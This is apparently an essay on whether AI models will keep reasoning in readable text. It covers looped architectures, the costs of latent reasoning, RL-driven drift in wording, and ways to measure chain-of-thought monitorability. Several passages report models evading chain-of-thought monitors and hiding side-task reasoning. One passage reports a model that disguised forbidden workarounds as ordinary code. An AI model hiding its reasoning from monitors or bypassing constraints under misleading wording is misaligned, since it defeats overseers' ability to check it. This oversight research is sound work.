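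With some further training, a developer can convert an ordinary model into one that loops, running layers more than once. *UpLoop* (2026) trained a finished model with 7 billion parameters to loop three times, which raised its average score over 17 benchmarks from 51.0 to 55.0. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a different method, also called *UpLoop*, that needs no extra training compute. They start with a shallow model, which takes less compute to train, then deepen it by copying layers and use the saved compute to run the middle layers repeatedly. At 1.3 billion parameters, the resulting model averaged 27.5 on 22 tasks, compared with 23.0 for an ordinary model of the same final size and total training compute.

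These results make it easy to believe that a company could go from one loop to three, but they don't show that it could go to thirty. If Astra performs 960 heavy operations per token, OpenAI would have to make it about ten times as deep to reach the stricter limit and about a hundred times as deep to reach Roger's.

Several of the experts Kahn quotes or describes were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning at all. According to the Astra essay, such a race is less likely if extra loops stop helping after the first few, as most of the experiments so far suggest.

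### What Astra still writes down

Astra's chain of thought gives more direct evidence than its architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra's chain of thought with GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the main tests, a second model reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The score multiplies how often the second model detects the behaviour when it is present by how often it correctly finds nothing when it is absent, so the second model can't score well by always reporting the behaviour.

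On average, readers did worse with Astra's chains of thought than with Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains that leave out or weaken the relevant evidence, including some that are empty or nearly empty. The gap was especially large at medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests.

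It remained on two others, where changing the task shifted Astra's answers but the reason given in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change. This shows that length doesn't explain everything, but it isn't evidence of long unwritten reasoning, since picking up a hint takes only one forward pass.

A shorter chain of thought can also mean that a model is more competent. Raschka argues that better models make fewer mistakes, so they write less text going back and trying again. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone would call Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer.

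This is probably part of the explanation, but tests show that Astra can also do far more than earlier models without written reasoning. OpenAI says Astra has a "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". A model that no longer needs to write a step down may still do it inside a forward pass.

Astra still depends on text for harder problems. OpenAI gave it programming work with secret side tasks, which were mathematics problems that take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor with access to its full record always found the mathematical reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. Astra therefore seems to have moved only short and medium-length reasoning out of text, and it still writes out long derivations.

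### Depth and control over the text

OpenAI's card also reports a sharp rise in "controllability", a model's ability to follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI wants this number to be low because a model with more control over its reasoning text could in principle make that text less informative.

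The company was "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause the rise. It found that controllability grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models, and was still looking for the reason. It was also fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it.

Redwood Research considers it consistent with the public evidence that greater depth contributed significantly to Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI's denial doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how well a model can control the text it writes, and depth can affect how much the model has to write. Extra loops could let Astra skip steps that Sol had to write out, even if reinforcement learning alone taught Astra to write in lowercase on request.

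*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later OpenAI study by a team that includes Pachocki, supports keeping them apart. It found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought, as does better prediction of text after pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can instead increase controllability. The team expects both trends to make models harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

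The study doesn't settle what happened in Astra, where OpenAI found that the two abilities rose together. But it qualifies Pachocki's September claim that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. Architecture is evidently one of the causes, even if others would be enough on their own. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing Sol's depth next to Astra's, or by comparing two models that differ only in their number of loops.

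### Other leading models

OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it gets better results with fewer tokens. On GDPval v2, a test of long professional tasks, it scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra and produced 22% fewer output tokens. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model is also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. None of this shows whether OpenAI added more loops, since a model can use fewer tokens either because it reasons more between them or because it wastes fewer.

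Anthropic and Google have disclosed even less that would help. No public evidence settles whether Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 loops its layers. Rumours that Anthropic's Mythos models are looped circulated in the spring of 2026, and a reader of the Astra essay recalled that people had pointed to a jump in results on one test of following links through a graph. OpenMythos, a program that tries to rebuild Mythos as a looped transformer, doesn't confirm the rumours. According to its disclaimer, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, it is a theoretical reconstruction based on public research and speculation, with no connection to Anthropic.

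The open Chinese models are easier to inspect. Kimi-K3 uses a form of attention called a DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory in each layer and updates it at every token. Like Coconut's feedback, this memory passes a list of numbers from token to token, but each layer's memory goes only to the same layer at the next token, and a computer can combine many updates at once instead of working through them in order. Redwood therefore counts DeltaNets as a moderate increase in opaque depth, far smaller than the increase from feeding back the top layer. The design has also spread to smaller models, such as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Digisensus tested, where 48 of the 64 layers use it.

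The clearest case of looping in a flagship model is GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 23 November 2026. It has about 750 billion parameters and runs 28 of its layers twice. iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a Russian news article, explains that Z.ai converted its existing model GLM-5 because looped models it trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones at equal compute. In a trial with 30 billion parameters, the conversion noticeably improved the model and took about 10% more training compute. Nanbeige's developers, working with a far smaller model, had found that training from scratch worked better than converting.

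Z.ai says GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, about three or four times its size. That would be a large gain from one extra pass through 28 layers. The Astra essay cites another looping study's estimate that two passes have the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by about 1.38, so GLM-5.4's additional training probably accounts for much of the improvement.

Inc. Russia reports that GLM-5.4 used 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on several benchmarks because the loops took over part of the computation that it would otherwise have written out. The shift is modest, and the model still writes a great deal. Z.ai says one of the model's weaknesses is overlong reasoning, in which it keeps rechecking and correcting its own conclusions.

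The second pass through 28 layers adds 112 heavy operations per token, so GLM-5.4 is no closer to Roger's limit than Astra is. Z.ai plans to release the model's weights after further safety work, which would let outsiders measure what the loops do. The company is also studying ways to give hard problems more loops than easy ones, and it plans to make its next model much larger, with more parameters and deeper computation.

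## Do the costs of training and running models favour text?

Astra and GLM-5.4 probably do more computing between words than earlier models, but they still reason in words. Whether developers move further away from text depends partly on the cost of training and running a model that passes numbers from step to step. So far the costs have favoured text, mainly because of how pretraining works. As developers spend more of their compute on RL, some of these costs matter less.

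### How much a token leaves behind

The best-known argument for moving reasoning out of text is that a token carries far less information than a model's internal state. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. If the residual stream has 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, it holds 262,144 bits, about 15,800 times as much. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) calls it "wasteful" to reduce compute-intensive internal reasoning to a single token at each step. The paper's looped model, Huginn, has a vocabulary of 65,536, so a token carries at most 16 bits, as many as one of the 5,280 numbers in its residual stream.

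These figures are capacities, and the next step rarely needs that much information. In the sum 29 + 57, adding the tens requires only one bit from the units column, which is whether to carry a 1. The model can still read much of the rest from the attention cache when it processes later tokens, and it can pass on more by writing more tokens.

*Reflections on Neuralese* warns against expecting the theoretical ratio in practice, and Coconut's results support this. Coconut used a small GPT-2 model with 768 numbers in its residual stream, which gives a ratio of nearly 800 at 16 bits per number. Coconut's reasoning was only three to ten times shorter than written reasoning, and bandwidth can't explain the reduction on the logic puzzles, where blank tokens did just as well. A model might learn to use a wide channel better with much more training, but nobody has shown this yet.

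Latent reasoning can in principle do everything written reasoning can, because a model that can feed back any list of numbers can feed back the embedding of a word. It can use other lists when they work better, but training may not find those lists at a reasonable cost. The theoretical gain is also limited. With enough written steps, a transformer can solve every problem in the class P, so latent steps can shorten the reasoning but wouldn't let a model solve problems outside P in any practical number of steps.

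Shorter reasoning would still be valuable. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that written reasoning is often redundant, and a chain of thought contains a lot of grammar and politeness that doesn't advance the solution. But developers can shorten the chain without replacing tokens with vectors. Ramji and colleagues designed their invented symbols to show this.

### What a latent step costs to run

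A latent step in a design like Coconut runs through all the layers, like a written token, so it mainly saves compute if the model needs fewer steps. It can skip only the scoring of every token in the vocabulary. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) replaced this scoring with a small network while the model reasons. They converted two existing text models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Both became more likely to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, for every k tested, and each reasoning step took less compute.

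The second benefit, not having to score the vocabulary, mostly disappears in large models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scoring takes roughly 15% of the arithmetic per token. In a model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the layers have about 320 billion weights and the scoring matrix has 1.6 billion, so skipping the scoring would save about 0.5% of the arithmetic.

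Loops instead increase the computation needed for each token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a choice between the quality and quantity of tokens, because with a fixed amount of computation, a model that thinks longer before each token can write fewer of them. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that looping through a block of layers also multiplies the time and cache memory the block needs. The extra time makes users wait longer, and the extra memory reduces how many of them a chip can serve at once.

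Reading would also be slower if a model needed the previous token's hidden state before it could process the next token. A standard transformer can process a 100,000-token codebase in parallel, while a fully recurrent model would have to read it one token at a time. A developer could switch off the hidden-state feedback during reading, but the model would then have to work well both with and without it. Slower reading would matter most for agents, which often read far more than they write.

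### Nobody has a library of latent thoughts

Pretraining data contains many examples of people reasoning in words, and nothing equivalent in vectors. A pretrained model can therefore write a passable chain of thought before reinforcement learning (RL) begins. If RL started from random hidden states, almost every attempt would fail, and the algorithm would have few successes to reinforce. RL feedback is also sparse. Pretraining gets 10,000 predictions to correct from a 10,000-token text, while RL gets at most one bit from an attempt of the same length that a program marks right or wrong.

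Most latent designs get around this by learning from text. *CoLT* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, divides written solutions into steps and trains one hidden state to stand for each step. The finished model reasons without text, but its training still needs written solutions from people or from another model. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "imitation-bound". They learn compressed versions of existing written solutions, which gives them little chance to discover a better way of thinking.

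Geiping and colleagues have a good answer to the data problem. Their model, Huginn, learned to use its loops during pretraining on ordinary text, without examples of latent reasoning. This worked because it was trained only to predict the next token and could use the loops in any way that helped. Huginn's loops all happen within one token, though. A model could also learn from ordinary text to pass hidden states from token to token, but its pretraining would then lose the speed that made transformers successful.

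### Ten thousand positions at once

A model with 100 layers can process a 10,000-token training text in 100 sequential steps. The text already exists, so the model doesn't have to generate each token before processing the next. Each layer processes all 10,000 positions together, then passes the results to the next layer.

Now suppose that each position also needs the top layer's result from the position before. Position 2 can't start until position 1 has gone through all 100 layers, so processing the text takes 10,000 × 100, or 1 million, steps in a row. The total arithmetic is about the same, but most of the hardware sits idle.

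The developer could keep the hardware busy by training on more texts in parallel. If the ordinary model uses 1,000 of these texts per weight update, it processes 10 million tokens at once. To match that, the recurrent model would need 10 million texts, or 100 billion tokens, per update. A pretraining run on 20 trillion tokens would then contain 200 updates instead of 2 million. Beyond a certain point, extra texts hardly improve an update, so the model would learn far less from the same data.

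The alternative is to let training take longer. Suppose each layer takes at least 60 microseconds per update, including the time to correct its weights. Over 2 million updates, these steps take at least 3.3 hours for the ordinary model and at least 3.8 years for the recurrent model. Real runs take much longer than the minimum, but developers rarely train for more than about six months, because better chips and methods keep arriving. Looping twice through all the layers would raise the minimum only from 3.3 to 6.7 hours, which helps explain why developers have tried loops first.

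Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single forward pass of a transformer falls inside the class TC⁰. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), they argue that transformers have this limit because they are so parallel, and that any other architecture developers can train at massive scale will probably have a similar one.

The best reply so far comes from Apple. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, sped up the training of recurrent neural networks, an older design in which each hidden state h depends on the previous one and on the current input x:

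h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

Their method starts with a guess for all the states, checks how well each one fits the one before, and corrects them all together, using a linear approximation of f. For 10,000 tokens, each correction takes about 14 rounds, because the computer can combine the linear steps in pairs. Three corrections were enough for every network they tried, so the whole process takes about 42 rounds instead of 10,000 sequential steps. The method ran up to 665 times faster than computing the states in order, and they trained networks with 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size.

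This method would be hard to apply to a model like Coconut. The method has to track how every number in one state affects every number in the next, which means 268 million values at each position for a state of 16,384 numbers. Danieli and colleagues simplified their networks so that most of these values were zero. A model that feeds the output of 100 transformer layers back into the first layer has no such simple structure.

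The method's reliance on few corrections also limits what it can train. If three corrections are enough, the result evidently didn't depend on thousands of steps that had to happen in order. A network that used its hidden state for something like repeated hashing would probably need many more, and at some point computing the states one by one would be quicker. So the method makes recurrence practical mainly where the model isn't using it for very long chains of reasoning.

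### Corrections that fade or explode

Long latent chains are also difficult to train. Training sends corrections backwards through the computation, and each step multiplies them by some factor. After 1,000 steps, a correction that shrinks by 1% per step is down to 0.004% of its original size, while one that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times larger. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1990s. Text avoids it because ordinary training doesn't send corrections back through the tokens, so the chain is never longer than one forward pass.

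When training Huginn, Geiping and colleagues sent corrections back through only the last eight loops, which kept memory use manageable however many loops the model ran. They also had to rescale the numbers before and after each part of a layer in the full-sized model, though small models worked without this.

Truncation works for Huginn partly because every loop uses the same four layers, so updates computed from the last eight loops also change the earlier ones. It would work less well for a long latent chain that depends on an early decision. If a model makes a choice at step 200 that only helps at step 5,000, corrections that reach back only eight steps can't link the result to the choice.

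### What a model gains by choosing a word

Some of what sampling discards is noise. If each latent step adds a random error of 1% and nothing removes it, the errors add up to about 32% after 1,000 steps. A model that writes its intermediate results turns a slightly blurred 7 into an exact 7, so small errors never build up. If the error is large enough to turn the 7 into an 8, writing it down makes things worse, but the model can still notice the 8 later and go back. A latent model could learn to clean up its own states, but this would take additional training.

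Choosing a word also commits the model to one path. *The Latent Space* lists keeping several paths open among the main advantages of latent reasoning. But Wu and colleagues found that pretrained models reasoning with blended tokens mostly followed the most likely path anyway. A text model can also explore alternatives by backtracking in its chain of thought or by making several separate attempts.

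RL needs those separate attempts, and sampling text already makes them differ. With latent chains, researchers have to add noise, and it has to be a kind that leads to different ideas rather than just damaging the reasoning.

None of these advantages requires the tokens to be words. Ramji and colleagues' symbols are also discrete, and RL can train them, but people can't read them. The advantages of sampling therefore favour tokens in general, and a developer's reason to start with human language is mainly the pretraining data.

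Human thinking offers weak evidence in both directions. Geiping and colleagues point out that people do a lot of their thinking before they say a word, and hope that latent reasoning can capture spatial thinking and physical intuition. Albert Einstein described his thinking as largely wordless, and some people report no inner monologue. A 2015 study by Langland-Hassan and colleagues found no correlation between impaired inner speech and problems with attention or planning, though it tested only 11 patients and measured inner speech solely by their ability to rhyme silently.

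On the other hand, many people find it hard to think without words, and most of us use paper for a long calculation. People may do this for the same reason that sampling helps a model, which is that a written result doesn't fade or drift. But brains aren't pretrained on trillions of words in parallel, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method makes a model cheaper to train and run.

### When RL takes most of the compute

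Many of the costs of moving away from text arise in pretraining, whose share of training compute has fallen. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining, after which developers turned to RL. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, so pretraining may grow again alongside RL.

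Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company, which makes a code editor, spent more compute on the later training of this programming model than had gone into pretraining its base model. The model still reasons in text, and RL taught it to write summaries of its work when it runs out of context. A large share of RL is evidently not enough by itself to move a model away from text. But Cursor started from a finished text model, and a company that designs its next model from scratch has more freedom to depart from text.

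During RL, transformers and recurrent models both have to generate their attempts one token at a time, so the transformer loses much of its advantage. The research group Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that developers use 15% to 35% of their chips' peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL. The transformer still keeps an advantage when updating its weights, because it can process all the tokens of a finished attempt in parallel.

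A rough calculation shows how far this could shift the balance. Let P be the compute for pretraining an ordinary model, and R the compute for its RL and for serving its users. Suppose a latent design multiplies the cost of pretraining by c, saves a fraction s of R, and is equally capable. It uses less compute overall if

s · R > (c − 1) · P

If s is 20%, a design that needs 28% more pretraining compute, as the full-bandwidth transformer did, breaks even when R is 1.4 times P. A design that needs 100 times as much pretraining compute breaks even when R is 495 times P. The growth of RL could therefore soon justify approximations of recurrence that add little pretraining compute, but it is very unlikely to justify pretraining one token at a time.

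The cheapest option is to pretrain an ordinary text model and convert it afterwards, which keeps c close to 1. RL then becomes the difficult part. It works by changing the probability of each step, and a hidden state, unlike a written token, has no probability because the model just computes it and passes it on.

You and colleagues constructed a substitute. They run each latent step four times while randomly switching off parts of the network, which gives four slightly different states with a mean μ and a variance σ². They then score the state h that the attempt actually used as if it came from a bell curve around that mean, where d is the length of the state:

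log p(h) = −(d/2) · log(2πσ²) − ‖h − μ‖² / (2σ²)

Training moves μ towards h if the attempt succeeds and away from h if it fails. It treats the sampled states as fixed targets, much as ordinary RL treats written tokens. You et al. also trained the model to decide when to stop, with a limit of 12 latent steps.

They applied this to Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose in all 12 combinations of model, method and test, in the best case from 45% to 57%. But the average single-attempt accuracy of the strongest model, CODI on Llama, rose only from 54.6% to 55.0%. DeepSeek's tests and models were very different, but latent RL has clearly not produced a jump like the one DeepSeek got from RL on written reasoning.

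Turing Post's *What if AI stops thinking in words?* cites four recent attempts to make RL work on latent reasoning and concludes that the difficulty of combining the two is no longer an obstacle. That seems premature, because one of the four, Dropout-GRPO, improved its baseline only from 27.29% to 29.01%, and the article itself notes that nobody has demonstrated any of this at frontier scale.

Looped models have also had problems with RL. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) reports that attempts to improve them with standard RL had failed, and that rewarding the latent steps as well as the outcome gave better results. If Astra is looped, OpenAI must have found a way to make RL work with a few loops, since RL was an important part of Astra's training.

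RL also still depends on good pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between the two. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, extra RL couldn't make up for weaker pretraining. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports a similar pattern in Cursor's much larger model, which performed better after RL the better it had predicted text beforehand. A developer who accepts somewhat worse pretraining in order to use recurrence may therefore lose some of the benefit of RL too.

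The argument from parallel training weakens most as RL grows, because generating attempts is slow for every architecture. The argument from training time weakens for the same reason. Methods like that of You and colleagues don't need to send corrections through the whole chain, so if they work in large models, unstable gradients will matter less too. The lack of latent examples to imitate matters less once a model can learn from its own attempts, though it must start out able to succeed at some of them.

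More RL doesn't make it more efficient to run extra loops or to read a long document one token at a time. It also doesn't remove the advantage of discarding small errors at each step, and that advantage should grow if RL teaches models to reason for longer.

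## If models keep writing their reasoning, will it stay readable?

Sampling works with a private code as well as it does with English, so a developer could keep the chain of thought and still end up with one that nobody can follow. For the text to show people how a model reasons, three things have to be true:

- The reasoning passes through tokens.
- People can understand the tokens.
- The tokens do the work of reaching the answer.

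A model can meet some of these conditions without the others. Ramji and colleagues' invented symbols carry information that the model uses, but people can't read them. Readable text can also have nothing to do with the model's answer. OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

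### How RL changes the wording

When RL rewards only results, every token in a successful attempt becomes more probable, whether or not it helped. In the earlier example of DeepSeek's method, with 4 right attempts out of 16, each right one counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. If an odd word appears in half the right attempts and half the wrong ones, its pushes cancel out:

2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 ≈ 0

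If the word happens to appear in 3 right attempts and 5 wrong ones, the total is about +2.3, and training makes the word more common. So wording that makes no difference can drift in any direction, because nothing in the reward pulls it back towards English. If wording helps even slightly, training keeps making it more common.

Developers often penalise length as well, because long chains of thought are expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) penalised a long attempt only if the model could already solve the problem and had found a shorter solution. Responses became 20% to 40% shorter, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The team trained only on mathematics, but the model also wrote less when programming or answering general-knowledge questions. Shortening a chain may just remove repetition,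 which makes it easier to read, but it may also remove explanations a reader needs.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that models could eventually do better with concepts that humans don't use, because human concepts would limit them. According to the paper, this is likely only at very high levels of capability.

### Shorthand

*The Unintelligibility is Ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a length penalty and a reward for sticking to one language. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model started in nearly complete sentences. Later it dropped verbs such as "is", left out the spaces after commas and abbreviated the animals' names.

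This shorthand hardly compresses anything, though it looks like the beginning of a compressed private language. "Dog" is one token, while the model's abbreviation "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out in full. The essay concludes that the model was imitating the hurried notes people write for themselves. It also cites a chain of thought in which a Chinese phrase contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, but a model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error from human text.

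A model that imitates human notes may still write reasoning that people can't read. Several people who commented on the essay compared drifting chains of thought to their own private notes, which they doubted anyone else could follow.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model playing unfamiliar turn-based games in which it could choose what notes to carry forward. Astra developed its own algebraic shorthand for each game. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms in the game. Another note lists the screen coordinates of the controls. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were unusually precise and dense.

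Someone who knows the game can work out what these notes mean, as ARC Prize did, but anyone else would be lost, as with most technical notation. Astra wrote these notes to be kept, so its private chain of thought, which OpenAI doesn't publish, may look different.

### Mixed languages

Reasoning that switches between languages is easier to follow, because people and programs can translate it. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to mathematics questions asked in Chinese and 0.6% of its answers to those asked in English. The model switched slightly more often in longer chains of thought.

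Switching languages while reasoning may help or hurt accuracy. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) studied 15 models and found that switches that kept the meaning accurate correlated with correct answers, while very frequent switching correlated with wrong ones. Problem difficulty could explain part of the second correlation, since models may both switch more and fail more on harder problems.

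Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of reasoning tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, 34 times the share in GPT-5. These figures come from OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. According to a longer quotation in the comments on *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, the foreign words often made sense in the sentence and were more common when the model had got stuck repeating itself.

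### o3's strange vocabulary

The reasoning of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, is much harder to explain as shorthand. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* quotes a line from its chain of thought, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published that September: "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". o3 often wrote like this. Commenters on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* point out that it used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as the word appears in ordinary web text. It used such words more on graduate-level science questions than in tests for scheming, so they were probably not mainly a code for hiding plots.

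One commenter, who had worked on the study, attributes most of the repetition to safety training, which came after the main RL and trained the chain of thought directly. Before that stage, o3 repeated itself much less, but it already used words with meanings they don't have in English. The commenter thinks rewarding only outcomes normally causes this kind of drift.

Another commenter read chains of thought from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models and found them all much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more RL. If RL on outcomes usually led to language like o3's, at least a few of them should write that way. The reply was that their developers may have trained the reasoning to be readable, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic, for example, reportedly trained the chain of thought directly in models before Claude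 4.5, and later models learned from the earlier ones' reasoning.

The objection is fair, so the other models' clear English is weak evidence that language stays readable without help. But it does show that developers can train models that are more capable than o3 and have reasoning people can read. The problem in o3 looks more like a fault in one company's training than a necessary consequence of better reasoning.

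### Hidden and misleading meanings

Deliberate encoding would be a different problem, because the text would look normal while carrying a second meaning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can use such encoding to hide reasoning it needs.

However, reasoning in plain English can also mislead, and a test for odd vocabulary wouldn't detect it. In programming tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as an ordinary way of organising the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote openly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers Astra's wording more ambiguous and consistent with motivated reasoning, but doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

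### Measuring readability

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything the person would need to produce the same output. They had a language model score both, and first tested this method on chains of thought they had damaged on purpose. Several frontier models from 2025 then scored high on both measures when answering difficult benchmark questions.

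A strong language model may understand text that a weaker reader can't. So Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how much a chain of thought helps a weak model. They showed two small models growing portions of each of 84,396 chains from 12 open models, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer.

They conclude that the best-performing and most efficient models help weak readers least, but their ranking only partly supports this. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model and the most accurate of the 12, ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, third and fourth in accuracy, ranked first and third for helpfulness. The correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.39, so more accurate models tended to be harder to follow.

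The exceptions wrote long, repetitive chains of thought, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote concise ones. A strong model can leave out a step it finds easy, which a weaker reader then has to work out. Astra's short chains of thought may cause the same difficulty for its monitors. Roytburg and colleagues couldn't test leading closed models such as GPT-5, whose developers show users only summaries of the reasoning.

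### Changing the text to see if the answer changes

Researchers test whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing the text and watching what the model does next. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with problems that Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had solved correctly in several written steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue.

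| Test | Normal accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is slightly unfair, since the GSM8K edits changed numbers or operations and the others inserted false statements. But when Jia and Mu altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, the model went wrong 64.5% of the time. The written steps seem to influence the model's answer more when the problem is difficult for it.

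Jia and Mu infer that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, but their experiment doesn't quite show that. The model kept writing after the altered step, so it could redo the calculation in text. A model that checks its work will also resist errors because it reads the text carefully. In the same experiment, a DeepSeek model with reasoning training was less likely to be misled, apparently for this reason.

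*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that models often respond to an answer stated in the altered text rather than to the altered reasoning. Some of Jia and Mu's edits stated a wrong answer outright, so part of the effect on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard could come from models copying that answer.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of changes to the reasoning of nine open models, on problems that all nine had solved. They inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or a false mathematical fact, among other things. The models usually recovered, often by writing "Wait" and going back to the problem, though recovery could make the chain of thought much longer.

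On mathematics, accuracy fell most consistently when another language model reworded the chain of reasoning so far while keeping its meaning. About 15% of sentences in normal chains expressed doubt, compared with about 8% in the continuations after rewording. Seven of the nine models also wrote less. The rewording had apparently removed phrases such as "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style.

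This matters for the rewording test that Redwood Research considered for detecting hidden meaning. If a model does worse when its reasoning is reworded, it may have lost a secret code or just an ordinary reminder to check its work. A good version of the test would have to preserve expressions of doubt.

Smaller edits suggest that some steps matter much more than others. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced the kind of steps that had looked unnecessary in its earlier tests, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. On the ProntoQA logic puzzles, the same change lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, probably because each step there depends closely on others. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models. The reasoning influenced the outputs, but the models didn't acknowledge it.

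Even when every step of a model's reasoning is readable, readers can't easily tell from the wording which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured a step's importance by having the model finish the problem 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and its chance of reaching its eventual answer didn't change. Later, a similar sentence about the coordinates of one point led it to a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read such reasoning did better than a simple baseline at finding the important steps, but far worse than they could have done.

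### Text that the model can't do without

A model can write a chain of thought to fit an answer it has already reached, but only if it can reach that answer in a single forward pass. If it can't, the text must contain information that led to the answer, which makes it much better evidence of how the model reasoned.

The most direct test of whether a model needs its written reasoning is to remove it. When He et al. did this with Qwen3-32B on the AIME exam, accuracy collapsed, so the model clearly needed most of that reasoning, however it might have responded to a change in a single step.

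By contrast, some evidence that a model has its answer early is weaker than it looks. Du and colleagues tracked how likely a small Qwen3 model was to reach the right answer from each point in its reasoning. The chance stayed above one half throughout in 61% of responses with thinking mode on, and in 24% with it off. They conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But they estimated the chance at the start by having the model write complete new responses. A high chance at the start therefore means that most of the model's chains of thought succeed, and the model might still fail without one.

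A model that needs to reason in text could come to need a private notation that people can't read. Models also need text for fewer and fewer tasks, as Astra's results without written reasoning show.

### When training the answer changes the reasoning

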